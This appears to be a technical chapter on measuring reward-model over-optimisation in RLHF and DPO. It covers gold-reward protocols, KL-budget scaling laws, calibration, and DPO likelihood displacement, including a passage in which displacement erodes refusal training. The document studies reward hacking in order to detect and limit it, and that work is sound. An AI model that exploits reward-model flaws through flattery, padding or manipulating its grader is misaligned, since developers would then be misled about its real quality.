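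4. **Read the highest-scoring responses.** A random sample can easily miss a rare error. In the three-answer example, 100 random answers have a 37% chance of containing no odd answer at all. If a developer instead draws 16 answers per prompt and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward, about 15% of the kept answers will be odd.

5. **Score the known types of failure.** List the failures that would matter most, such as flattery, confident errors or padding, and label a sample of the policy's responses accordingly. If one type has a higher average reward than the responses it could replace, expect training to make it more common, even if the signal's overall accuracy is high. Luo and colleagues found that gentler optimisation only slowed the growth of such failures, so the better response is to correct the reward before training begins.

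## Measuring how much optimisation a reward model can bear

The checks in the previous section can reveal errors in a reward model before training starts, but not how far a developer can optimise the policy against the model before those errors outweigh the benefit. Gao and colleagues measured this by replacing the human labellers with a large reward model, which can score as many responses as an experiment needs. Many later studies have used the same procedure.

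### The gold-reward protocol

1. **Fix a gold model.** Its scores count as the truth. Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters from InstructGPT, OpenAI's early instruction-following model. Researchers usually make the gold model much larger than the proxies. According to *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), this imitates the real situation, in which human preferences are too complex for a finite network to capture.
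2. **Label comparisons.** The starting policy writes pairs of responses, and the one with the higher gold score becomes the chosen response. Gao and colleagues made 100,000 such pairs and kept 10% for validation.
3. **Train the proxies.** These learn only from the labels and never see the gold scores. Theirs had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters.
4. **Optimise against each proxy.** They used best-of-N sampling and PPO, mostly with a policy of 1.2 billion parameters and no KL penalty.
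5. **Plot both rewards against KL divergence.** They shifted the scores so that the starting policy averaged zero, and scaled the gold scores to a variance of one. A gold reward of 1 is therefore a gain of one standard deviation.

With best-of-N, one large pool of scored responses is enough to estimate the whole curve, because a formula gives the average result over all subsets of any smaller size. For short answers, the usual KL formula is less accurate than the estimator from Beirami and colleagues, which also accounts for the probability of the selected response.

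The curves are averages over many prompts, and the results for single prompts are much less orderly. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the winner among 10 draws was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. Among 100 draws, a description of a tornado won. Its proxy score was 0.90, against 0.23 for the sponge, but its gold score was −0.34. Among 30,000 draws, an answer about potholes won, and the gold score rose to 0.55.

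### The two curves and their peaks

Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence, and $R$ the gain in gold reward over the starting policy. Gao and colleagues found that these two formulas fit their results well:

$$R_{\text{BoN}}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

The first is for best-of-N and the second for reinforcement learning, each with its own $a$ and $b$. The coefficient $a$ describes the early gain, and $b$ describes how quickly the proxy's errors erode it.

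To see where the square root comes from, suppose that rewards under the reference policy are Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$. The exponential tilt then raises the mean reward by $\sigma^2/\beta$ and produces a KL divergence of $\sigma^2/(2\beta^2)$, so the gain is $\sigma\sqrt{2D_{\text{KL}}}$. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) proves that no training method can exceed this gain if the tails of the reward distribution are no heavier than a Gaussian's.

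Gao and colleagues found the rest of each formula by trial and error. They chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000 (about 6 nats), and it then predicted the results up to N = 60,000 (about 10 nats). The reinforcement-learning formula cannot be right near the start of training, where its slope is infinite, but the alternatives they tried extrapolated worse or needed an extra parameter.

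To find the best-of-N peak, set the derivative $a - 2bd$ to zero:

$$d^* = \frac{a}{2b}, \qquad D_{\text{KL}}^* = \frac{a^2}{4b^2}, \qquad R^* = \frac{a^2}{4b}$$

With $a = 1$ and $b = 0.25$, the gain peaks at 1 when $d = 2$, a KL divergence of 4 nats. Solving $\log N - (N-1)/N = 4$ gives N ≈ 147 draws. The gain falls back to zero at $d = 4$, or 16 nats, which would take about 24 million draws to reach.

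For reinforcement learning, the derivative is $a - b - b\log d$, so

$$d^* = e^{a/b - 1}, \qquad D_{\text{KL}}^* = e^{2(a/b - 1)}, \qquad R^* = b\,d^*$$

With $a = 1$ and $b = 0.4$, the gain peaks at about 1.8 when $d \approx 4.5$, a KL divergence of about 20 nats, and falls to zero at about 148 nats. These coefficients are illustrative, so the two examples do not show which method is better.

The exponential makes the second peak hard to locate. The peak is at 20 nats if the true $b$ is 0.4, but at 35 if it is 0.36 and at 13 if it is 0.44. The curve is flat near its top, though, so a developer who stopped at 13 or 35 nats when $b$ was really 0.4 would lose at most 5% of the gain.

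### What moves the peak

Larger proxies had a smaller $b$, so they could be optimised further before the gold reward peaked. By the best-of-N formula, halving $b$ doubles the peak gain and quadruples the KL divergence at which it occurs. The coefficients changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the parameter count, and a single value of $a$ worked for every size in reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues could therefore predict the peak gold reward for different proxy sizes.

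Training proxies on more comparisons gave higher gold rewards and less over-optimisation, but the coefficients followed no clear rule. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. Making four passes over the same data instead of one left the gold reward unchanged, while one pass over four times as much data raised it substantially.

**Policy size.** A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less gold reward from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, because it started with a higher gold reward. Gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both policies. This comparison covers only two sizes.

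A KL penalty made training settle at a lower divergence, but the gold reward at any given divergence was the same as without it, so the penalty in effect worked like early stopping. It also widened the gap between the proxy and gold rewards. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings, so it is weak evidence against using a penalty elsewhere.

**Fresh labels.** Developers can also stop partway, collect comparisons of the current policy's responses, train a new reward model and continue. If $k$ rounds each cover a distance $d/k$ and the coefficients stay the same, adding up the gains gives

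$$R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(a - b\log d + b\log k)$$

In the example above, four rounds would raise the gain at $d = 4.5$ from 1.8 to 4.3. This is probably far too optimistic. The formula predicts that the gain grows without limit as rounds get shorter, because it relies on the steep initial slope that Gao and colleagues distrust.

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of RLHF with a 410-million-parameter policy, proxy reward models of 70 or 160 million parameters, and a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model. Each round added comparisons on 1,000 instructions. In the first round, the gold reward collapsed once divergence passed about 200 nats. By the fourth round, it stayed positive even at high divergence when each round restarted from the original policy, though some over-optimisation remained. Most methods gained little after the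 third round.

Training each new reward model on the comparisons from all rounds worked best. Restarting the policy each round was the safest choice, because policies that had already over-optimised were hard to repair with further training. These results support collecting fresh labels, but they do not test the formula for $k$ rounds, because the best procedure discards the distance covered in earlier rounds.

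### How the number of comparisons limits the gain

Gao and colleagues left open how the achievable gain depends on the amount of preference data. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias propose an answer. With $M$ comparisons and a KL budget of $K$ nats, they find that the gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\, K)}$$

When $K$ is small, the budget limits the gain. When $K$ is large, the data does, and a larger budget no longer helps.

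The proof uses a simplified model. Each possible response has an independent gold reward, drawn from a Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$. Each response is a valid answer to a given prompt with probability $p$, so comparisons are useful for more prompts when $p$ is larger. The starting policy has no information about the rewards.

The first half of the proof shows that no policy can do better than

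$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\big(K,\ \log(1+2pM)\big)}$$

The limit set by $K$ follows from a standard inequality relating a policy's average reward to its divergence. For any $t > 0$, the inequality bounds the gain by $K/t + t\sigma^2/2$, and minimising this over $t$ gives $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$.

The limit from $M$ follows from the number of responses in the data. $M$ comparisons include at most $2M$ different responses, of which at most $2pM$ on average are valid answers to the prompt. The data carries no information about responses outside it, so choosing one of them gains nothing on average. Even if the rewards of all the valid responses in the data were known, a policy could at best choose the one with the highest reward, and the expected maximum of $m$ Gaussian draws is at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\log m}$ above the mean. The 1 inside the logarithm allows for prompts with no valid answer in the data.

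The second half shows that a policy can come close to this limit. Take about $\sqrt{2M}$ responses and compare every pair, which uses at most $M$ comparisons and reveals their full ranking. For each prompt, draw about $e^K$ of the valid ones at random and choose the highest-ranked. Choosing one of $s$ responses costs at most $\log s$ nats, so this stays within the budget. When both $K$ and $p\sqrt{2M}$ are large, the gain is close to

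$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\big(K,\ \log(p\sqrt{2M})\big)}$$

Since $\log\sqrt{2M}$ is half of $\log 2M$, the two limits differ by a factor of at most about $\sqrt2$ for a fixed $p$ and large $M$. The construction also works when the labels contain random errors that follow the Bradley-Terry model. It then ranks each response by the share of comparisons it wins, and the loss from ranking errors shrinks to zero as the number of responses grows.

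The upper limit therefore rises slowly as data is added. With $p = 1$, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises it from $3.8\sigma$ to $5.2\sigma$, an increase of 37% for 500 times as much data.

To test the law, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold model from the Llama family and Qwen3 proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, then drew 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts. For each proxy, they recorded the highest average gold reward at any N. They repeated this with an exponential tilt of the same responses instead of best-of-N, and with noisy labels, about a third of which differed from the exact ones. The table shows the share of the variation in peak reward ($R^2$) that each of four formulas explained in some of these settings.

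| Proxy | Labels | Method | $\sqrt{\log M}$ | $\log M$ | $\sqrt{M}$ | $M$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | Exact | Best-of-N | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6B | Noisy | Best-of-N | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
| 0.6B | Noisy | Tilt | 0.947 | 0.949 | 0.767 | 0.527 |
| 1.7B | Noisy | Best-of-N | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |
| 4B | Exact | Tilt | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |

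The results clearly rule out growth in proportion to $M$ or $\sqrt M$. They distinguish much less clearly between $\sqrt{\log M}$ and $\log M$, which fits almost as well in general and slightly better for the smallest proxy with noisy labels. The two are hard to tell apart because $\log M$ only doubles over the tested range, from 6.4 to 12.6, and its square root is nearly a straight line there. With exact labels, statistical tests did favour the square root for the two larger proxies.

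The experiment also confounds the number of comparisons with the number of prompts. Every prompt came with 300 comparisons, so the smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest covered 1,000. The improvement may come as much from the variety of prompts as from the number of comparisons, so collecting more comparisons on the same prompts may not produce the same gain.

### Why a calibrated proxy would level off

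The data law describes a gain that rises and then stops rising, while Gao and colleagues' curves rise and then fall. The difference lies in the proxy. For their proof, Aouad and colleagues use an ideal one, which gives each response its posterior mean, that is, the average gold reward to expect given all the comparisons:

$$\hat r(i) = \mathbb{E}[R_i \mid \text{data}]$$

A policy that chooses responses using only the data and the prompt then has the same expected gold reward as expected proxy reward. A larger KL budget allows every policy that a smaller one does, so the highest achievable expected proxy reward cannot fall as the budget grows. Since that policy's expected gold reward is equal, it cannot fall either. Both level off once the policy makes full use of the data.

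If the gold reward falls while the proxy reward rises, the proxy must therefore be miscalibrated, because it overrates the responses that strong optimisation selects. Suppose that one response has won most of its many comparisons, while another has won its only comparison, against a strong opponent. An ordinary reward model might score the second one higher, but the posterior mean would lower that score because it rests on a single comparison. Among thousands of responses, the highest scores tend to go to those that the reward model has overrated. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun et al., 2025) compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the winning bidder has usually overestimated the item's value.

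A gap between the proxy and gold rewards is less serious than a fall in the gold reward. If the proxy equals the gold reward plus independent Gaussian noise of the same variance, a proxy gain of 3 brings a gold gain of 1.5. The gap keeps growing, but the gold reward never falls. Halving the proxy's scores would calibrate it without changing its ranking of responses. Because such noise cannot explain the fall in gold reward that Gao and colleagues observed, they attribute the fall mainly to responses unlike the proxy's training data.

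Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, make this precise for best-of-N. Rank responses by proxy score from 0 to 1, and let $Q(u)$ be the average gold reward at rank $u$. The result of best-of-N is then

$$V(N) = \int_0^1 Q(u)\,N u^{N-1}\,du$$

As N grows, the weight moves to the highest ranks. At N = 64, about half of it is in the top 1%. Gui and colleagues prove that $V$ can fall only if $Q$ turns downward somewhere. When the proxy's errors are independent of a bounded gold reward, the gold reward can keep improving if the errors are Gaussian, but it eventually returns to its starting level if they are heavy-tailed (extreme values are frequent). If bad responses have the largest errors, even Gaussian noise can make best-of-N worse than a random choice.

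Heavy tails in the reward model's error would also make a KL penalty ineffective. In *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024), Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso proved that some policies could then earn an arbitrarily high proxy reward while being no more useful than the starting model. The reward models they tested appeared to have light tails.

For problems with right and wrong answers, *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) gives a rough formula for the turning point. Suppose that the scores of correct answers have mean $\mu_c$ and standard deviation $\sigma_c$, those of wrong answers have $\mu_w$ and $\sigma_w$, and both are Gaussian. If correct answers score higher on average but wrong ones vary more, the best wrong answer catches up with the best correct one at about

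$$N^* = \exp\left(\frac{(\mu_c-\mu_w)^2}{2(\sigma_w-\sigma_c)^2}\right)$$

If correct answers' scores have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, and wrong answers' scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.5, this is about 7. If the wrong answers' standard deviation is 1.25 instead, it is about 3,000. Such a small difference in standard deviation would be easy to miss in a reward model's overall accuracy.

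### Setting a KL budget

The data law suggests a budget of about $\log(pM)$ nats, which is 9.9 nats for $M = 20{,}000$ comparisons and $p = 1$. The construction in the second half of the proof stops gaining at 5.3 nats. Nobody knows $p$ for a real dataset, and a value of 0.01 would lower the suggested budget to the same 5.3 nats. The law is more useful for adjusting a budget that already works. Ten times as much data justifies about 2.3 more nats.

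Even this applies only to best-of-N and the exponential tilt. In Wolf and colleagues' first round, $\log M$ was about 7, but the collapse came only after the divergence passed 200 nats. Much of the divergence in reinforcement learning can come from changes unrelated to the reward. The law also locates the point where further optimisation against an ideal proxy stops helping, but with a real proxy, harm may begin earlier.

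A developer therefore needs to measure the curve for the actual reward model and training method:

1. **Run a pilot past the expected peak.** Save checkpoints at several KL divergences, or draw one large pool of responses for best-of-N. Have a trusted judge score responses from each point on the same prompts.

2. **Fit the curve.** Dividing the gain by $d$ turns both formulas into straight lines, $R/d = a - b\,d$ for best-of-N and $R/d = a - b\log d$ for reinforcement learning. Suppose that best-of-N gains 0.75 at 1 nat and 0.94 at 2.25 nats. The line through these points gives $a = 1$ and $b = 0.25$, and so a peak at 4 nats. If the second measurement had been 0.98, the predicted peak would have been at 6 nats. An error of 0.04 is typical with about 600 scored responses per point, so measurements on both sides of the peak are much safer than extrapolation.

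3. **Stop somewhat before the peak.** By the best-of-N formula, using half the ideal KL divergence costs 9% of the gain and using twice as much costs 17%. For reinforcement learning, the losses are 5% and 8%.

4. **Check the choice on separate prompts.** The highest point on a noisy curve is partly luck.

5. **Measure again after any major change.** A new reward model, a new type of prompt or a different training algorithm can move the peak.

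Measuring a little beyond the first fall in gold reward is also worthwhile, because there could be a second peak. Khalaf and colleagues state that the gold reward under best-of-N has at most one turning point, which their HedgeTune algorithm searches for using responses with both proxy and true rewards. But the theorem from Gui and colleagues is weaker and allows as many turning points as $Q$ has.

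Gui and colleagues tested a budget chosen in this way. They took 13 reward models and five tasks with checkable answers, used half of the data to choose a limit on N, and evaluated it on the other half. In six of the 65 model-task pairs, all in code generation, the highest-scoring eighth of responses was worse than average. In those six, limiting N gave accuracy 9.2 percentage points higher than always using N = 32. Over all 65, the gain was 0.9 points. Over-optimisation was therefore rare in this test, but N = 32 is only about 2.5 nats, and a reward model that is safe there may still fail under stronger optimisation.

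A budget based on average reward still gives no protection against failures like the robot's wrong-drawer attempts, which spread while the average was rising.

### What a gold model leaves untested

The protocol measures how far the proxy departs from the gold model, but it cannot measure how far the gold model departs from what people want. Gao and colleagues call this the main limitation of their work. Human labellers sometimes prefer a response that only appears to do what they asked, and a gold model trained on their choices will sometimes score such responses higher too. A policy that learns to produce them will seem to improve on both rewards.

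Gold and proxy models may also share errors because they learned from similar text. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, both came from the GPT-3 family. The protocol cannot detect shared errors, so the true peak may come earlier than the measured one. Using a gold model from another family, as Aouad and colleagues did, probably reduces this problem but cannot remove it.

Gao and colleagues also caution against extrapolating their scaling laws to more capable systems. They expect that the laws may break down for policies that can deliberately manipulate a reward model, which the policies in their experiments were too weak to do.

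A gold model is also more consistent than people are. *AlpacaFarm* (2023) compared three sources of labels: crowdworkers, a varied set of simulated annotators with added random errors, and GPT-4 with a single prompt. With the first two, win rates rose and then fell as optimisation continued. With the single GPT-4 annotator, win rates did not fall, and best-of-1,024 looked much better than PPO, although human judges preferred PPO. This annotator agreed with the human majority slightly more often than the simulated set did (68% against 65%), but its labels were much less variable than human labels (0.10 against 0.35).

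Consistent labels don't always hide over-optimisation. Gao and colleagues' gold model was perfectly consistent, and its scores still fell clearly. Many of their proxy models were tiny, and may therefore have made the errors that inconsistent labels would otherwise cause. But a flat or rising curve under a single consistent judge is poor evidence that people would see no decline.

The best labels for measuring over-optimisation may also be the wrong ones for training. In the same study, human judges preferred the PPO model trained on the single GPT-4 annotator's labels to a baseline model 50% of the time, compared with 43% for the model trained on the noisy simulated labels and 44% for the model before preference training. A developer can therefore train on the most consistent labels available, but before relying on the measured peak, they should have several people compare responses from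 checkpoints on both sides of it.

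## Measuring over-optimisation when there is no reward model

DPO has no separate reward model, but the policy can still over-optimise its implicit reward. The usual symptom is that the loss keeps falling while a trusted judge rates the policy's own responses lower.

### What the DPO loss leaves open

Suppose the starting policy gives the chosen response to a prompt a probability of 0.2, the rejected response 0.2, and all other responses a combined 0.6. The table shows two policies that training might produce. The KL column assumes that the probabilities of the other responses stay in the same proportions to one another.

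| | Chosen | Rejected | Everything else | Log-ratio margin | KL from start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Policy A | 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.899 | 4.6 | 0.29 |
| Policy B | 0.4 | 0.004 | 0.596 | 4.6 | 0.26 |

In policy A, the chosen response's log-ratio is log(0.1/0.2) = −0.7 and the rejected response's is log(0.001/0.2) = −5.3, so the margin improves by 4.6. But the chosen response is half as likely as before, and unlabelled responses gain 0.299 in probability. Policy B has the same margin but makes the chosen response twice as likely. With $\beta = 0.1$, the loss falls from 0.693 to 0.489 in both cases, and the KL divergence is nearly the same.

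Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, give a simpler example. There are three possible responses and two labels in the data. One annotator preferred $y_1$ to $y_2$, and the other preferred $y_2$ to $y_1$. If the reference policy gives $y_1$ and $y_2$ equal probability, the best margin is zero. Any policy that also gives them equal probability achieves this, including one that puts nearly all its probability on $y_3$, which neither annotator saw.

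Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, derive what the data does determine. Let $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$ be the distributions of chosen and rejected responses, and assume that each pair combines independent draws from the two. Response $a$ then beats $b$ with frequency $\pi_w(a)\pi_l(b)$, and $b$ beats $a$ with frequency $\pi_w(b)\pi_l(a)$. DPO is a logistic regression, so its best fit matches the ratio of these frequencies, which gives

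$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y\mid x)}{\pi_l(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

For a response that appears in no pair, the fraction is 0/0, so the data doesn't determine its value. If a response appears only once, as in many datasets, the fraction is infinite or zero, and no finite policy reaches the optimum. The result then depends on how the network generalises and when training stops.

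Pan and colleagues also state a theorem that a gradient step leaves the probability of an unseen response unchanged. This cannot hold for every unseen response in policy A, because any probability the pair loses must move to other responses. The loss still has no term that favours good unseen responses over bad ones, which is the theorem's practical implication.

A separate reward model has the same gaps in its data. However, reinforcement learning samples new responses from the policy and computes the KL penalty on them, while DPO uses only the responses in its pairs. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, show what this does to DPO's built-in penalty. Near the start of training, when the log-ratio margin $\rho$ is small,

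$$-\log\sigma(\beta\rho) \approx \log 2 - \frac{\beta\rho}{2} + \frac{\beta^2\rho^2}{8}$$

The middle term widens the margin and the last term restrains it. If the pairs are fresh samples from the current policy, the gradient of the last term is proportional to the gradient of the KL divergence. With fixed pairs, this is roughly true only while the policy stays close to the reference policy. Once the policy moves further away, the last term restrains only the responses in the data and can push probability towards other responses. In a four-response example, the gradients of the last term and the KL divergence pointed in similar directions at high $\beta$ but could point in opposite directions at very low $\beta$.

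### Win rates rise and then fall

Rafailov and colleagues measured the effect on Pythia models (an older open family) with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model to summarise Reddit posts, then trained it for one epoch on about 92,000 preference pairs, using seven values of $\beta$ and three losses. Writing $u$ for $\beta$ times the log-ratio margin, the losses were:

- DPO: $-\log\sigma(u)$
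- IPO (identity preference optimisation): $(u-1)^2$
- SLiC (sequence likelihood calibration): $\max(0,\,1-u)$

GPT-4 Turbo compared the models' summaries of 256 held-out posts with the summaries in the dataset. With all three losses, the win rate rose and then fell as KL divergence increased. At low $\beta$, most runs reached their highest win rate after about a quarter of the data, and then the win rate fell while the divergence kept growing.

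The timing of the peak is approximate. The study tested only four checkpoints before the final one, and a quarter of the data was about 180 updates, the first 150 of which were a warm-up with a reduced learning rate. The peak came early in these runs, but there is no reason to expect it at 25% in others.

The 1-billion-parameter model drifted furthest from the reference policy and over-optimised almost immediately. The 6.9-billion-parameter model was more robust, and with IPO it showed little or no decline. IPO's loss is lowest at $u = 1$ and penalises any wider margin, which may explain its advantage. But SLiC's loss also stops rewarding margins beyond $u = 1$, and SLiC behaved much like DPO, so removing the incentive for wider margins is not enough.

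Rafailov and colleagues described the hump with Gao and colleagues' reinforcement-learning formula, replacing the gold reward with the win rate. The formula's error was half that of a quadratic in the KL divergence. A quadratic in the square root of the divergence fitted about as well as the formula, so the data supports a hump but doesn't clearly favour this formula over that quadratic.

They also tested how much the implicit reward depended on length by regressing each sampled response's log-ratio on its number of tokens. Length explained much more of the implicit reward in the smallest model than in the larger ones, and more at small KL budgets than at large ones. They suggest that a policy relies on simple features when it has little capacity or a small KL budget. Adding a length penalty to the 2.8-billion-parameter model's training objective did not remove the hump and may have made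 the decline worse. Length is therefore only one of the features that DPO can exploit.

Neither of the usual training statistics revealed over-optimisation. The implicit reward's accuracy on preference pairs had little or no correlation with the win rate for DPO and SLiC. For IPO the correlation was weak, and existed only because larger models did better on both measures. The training loss was no more informative.

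The 2024 study used models that were already old, but newer models show the same pattern. Rafailov and colleagues found it in Gemma 2 2B trained on dialogue data, and *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes humped curves as common across DPO and its variants. Nguyen and colleagues provide the best replication, having trained Llama 3.2 3B on summarisation for two epochs with three random seeds. At $\beta = 0.01$, both DPO and its length-penalised version peaked after 30–40% of the data, then declined as the KL divergence grew.

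In the Pythia experiments, people labelled the pairs and GPT-4 judged the results, so disagreement between the two could have caused part of the decline. The replication by Nguyen and colleagues rules out this explanation, because it used one gold reward model for both tasks and the win rate still fell. However, all of these models have fewer than 7 billion parameters, and the decline was milder in the larger Pythia models, so it may be milder still, or come later, in much larger models.

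### Why the chosen response loses probability

Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, explain how both responses in a pair can become less likely. Let $g_c$ and $g_r$ be the gradients of the chosen and rejected responses' log-probabilities with respect to the model's weights. A small DPO step changes the two log-probabilities by approximately

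$$\Delta\log\pi(y_c) \approx C\big(\|g_c\|^2 - g_c\cdot g_r\big), \qquad \Delta\log\pi(y_r) \approx C\big(g_c\cdot g_r - \|g_r\|^2\big)$$

where $C$ is positive. Subtracting the second from the first gives $C\|g_c - g_r\|^2$, which is never negative, so to this approximation the margin never shrinks. What happens to each response depends on the overlap $g_c\cdot g_r$, as these invented values with $C = 1$ show:

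| $\|g_c\|^2$ | $\|g_r\|^2$ | Overlap | Change in chosen | Change in rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 9 | 2 | +2 | −7 |
| 4 | 9 | 5 | −1 | −4 |
| 9 | 4 | 5 | +4 | +1 |

Yuan and colleagues call this effect gradient entanglement. The last row would be a serious problem if the rejected response were unsafe, because training would make that response more likely. The middle row seems to be more common with DPO. In their experiments, the rejected response often had the larger gradient, and DPO lowered the probability of both responses when training Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B on summaries.

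The overlap grows when the two responses share words. Yuan and colleagues showed this by training GPT-2 small to label the sentiment of tweets. The chosen response became more likely when the responses were just "Positive" and "Negative", but less likely when both ended in the same word, "sentiment". Its likelihood fell further when the shared ending was longer. The gradients of the two differing words pointed in opposing directions, while those of the shared words were often nearly parallel. Leaving the shared tokens out of the loss would therefore remove much of the overlap, which is an argument for token selection.

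Training on selected tokens would not remove every cause of likelihood displacement. *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024), by Razin, Malladi and colleagues, defines this as a fall in the average log-probability of the chosen responses while the loss also falls, and finds it even when models are trained on one prompt at a time with single-token responses. Displacement is benign if the probability moves to equally good responses, and catastrophic if it moves to much worse ones.

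| Model | Chosen | Rejected | Probability of chosen | Notable gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | No | Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma 2B | No | Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | yes, Yeah |
| Llama 3 8B | Yes | No | 0.99 → 0.03 | other spellings of "yes" |
| Llama 3 8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |

The figures show the largest fall during training, averaged over ten prompts. When the chosen and rejected words had similar meanings, the probability often moved to words with the opposite meaning.

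Yuan and colleagues prove that the chosen response always gains when each response is a single token. Their proof keeps the model's hidden states fixed, whereas Razin and colleagues let them change, so the two results only seem to contradict each other. A language model scores each token by taking the dot product of its output vector and the current hidden state, and a DPO step moves the hidden state in the direction of the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's.

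Suppose that "No" has the output vector (−1, 1), "Never" has (−2, 0) and "Yes" has (1, 1). The difference between "No" and "Never" is (1, 1). Moving the hidden state by that amount separates the pair as intended, leaving the score of "No" unchanged and lowering the score of "Never" by 2, but it also raises the score of "Yes" by 2.

For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derived a score for each pair, the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES):

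$$\text{CHES} = H_c\cdot H_r - \|H_c\|^2$$

$H_c$ and $H_r$ are the sums of the model's hidden states over the positions in the chosen and rejected responses. A high score means that the model represents the two responses similarly. Computing the score takes one pass over the dataset and no training. When models were trained on groups of 512 pairs with different scores, the chosen responses lost more probability in higher-scoring groups and became more likely in low-scoring ones. The edit distance between the two responses did not predict these drops in probability.

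Displacement can undo safety training. Razin and colleagues had Gemma 2B and Llama 3 8B each write two responses to each unsafe prompt, and labelled refusals as better than compliant answers. For more than 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals. After DPO on these pairs, the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama, with similar falls on new prompts. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores raised refusal rates. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well, but refusal rates fell again when more pairs were kept.

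A fall in the chosen response's probability is not always a bad sign. Rafailov and colleagues found that as this fall grew larger on held-out pairs, the win rate first rose and then declined. Razin and colleagues also think such displacement is often harmless in general instruction-following. A developer therefore has to find out which responses gained the probability that the chosen response lost.

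### Pairs that the policy would not write itself

Recent comparisons support on-policy pairs as a remedy only for some models. These pairs might help because the policy being trained generates them, so they cover the responses it produces.

When other models write the preference pairs, the variety of those models matters. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) tested a recipe that takes two models from one family and always labels the larger model's response as the chosen one. This consistently did worse than collecting responses from many models and having a language model judge them. Drawing models from several families, and ranking them by benchmark results instead of size, improved on the two-model recipe for most of the models tested.

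*CroCo* (2026) supports using on-policy pairs. EuroLLM-9B improved in 10 of 14 settings when it trained on its own responses. When it trained on responses from aya-3B instead, with everything else unchanged, the gains never exceeded 1.7 points and were often zero or slightly negative. *CroCo* attributes the difference to which model wrote the responses rather than to their quality, but the two are hard to separate because changing the model that writes the responses also changes the responses.

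*Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) has the most informative comparison. It used the same prompts for every dataset and labelled all the pairs with PairRM, a small model that compares two responses. The off-policy responses came from UltraFeedback, a public dataset with answers from many models. The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 after one round of DPO. The last column shows how often PairRM preferred the policy's own response to an UltraFeedback response before that round.

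| Starting model | Start | Off-policy pairs | On-policy pairs | Own response preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 24.6% | 27.7% | 34.0% | 62% |
| Zephyr 7B | 8.1% | 20.8% | 13.7% | 40% |
| Zephyr 7B after an off-policy round | 20.8% | 23.8% | 33.3% | 66% |
| Phi-2 | 5.8% | 6.0% | 4.2% | 23% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 5.4% | 7.2% | 4.9% | 35% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 1.8% | 1.3% | 1.0% | 22% |

Sun and colleagues conclude that a weak policy first needs varied responses from elsewhere, because it rarely writes good ones to learn from. Its own responses become more useful once it writes good ones more often. The last column gives a test that selects on-policy pairs if the labeller prefers the policy's responses more than half the time. The paper's printed formula swaps the two counts, but its algorithm and results fit the version given here. The test picked the better source in 14 of 15 DPO comparisons,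 although in four of them the sources differed by less than one percentage point.

The source with better responses does not always produce the larger gain. Sun and colleagues also trained Zephyr on pairs written by Llama 3, which were better than UltraFeedback's but less varied. In the first round, the Llama 3 pairs raised the win rate by 5.4 points, compared with 12.7 for UltraFeedback. In the second, they raised it by 8.6 points, compared with 3.0. Variety therefore seems to matter more at first and quality later.

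The quality of the chosen responses matters most. When Pan and colleagues kept the chosen responses fixed and varied the quality of the rejected ones, results barely changed. Better chosen responses led to better policies regardless of the rejected ones. In their formula, if the rejected responses come from the reference policy and $\beta = 1$, the DPO solution is exactly the distribution of chosen responses, so the policy can only be as good as the chosen responses.

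On-policy pairs also have risks. The pairs that lowered refusal rates were on-policy, and many were nearly identical in meaning. In one of Sun and colleagues' runs with SLiC instead of DPO, Llama 3's win rate fell from 28.9% to 12.7% when training switched from off-policy to on-policy pairs, although the test had favoured on-policy pairs.

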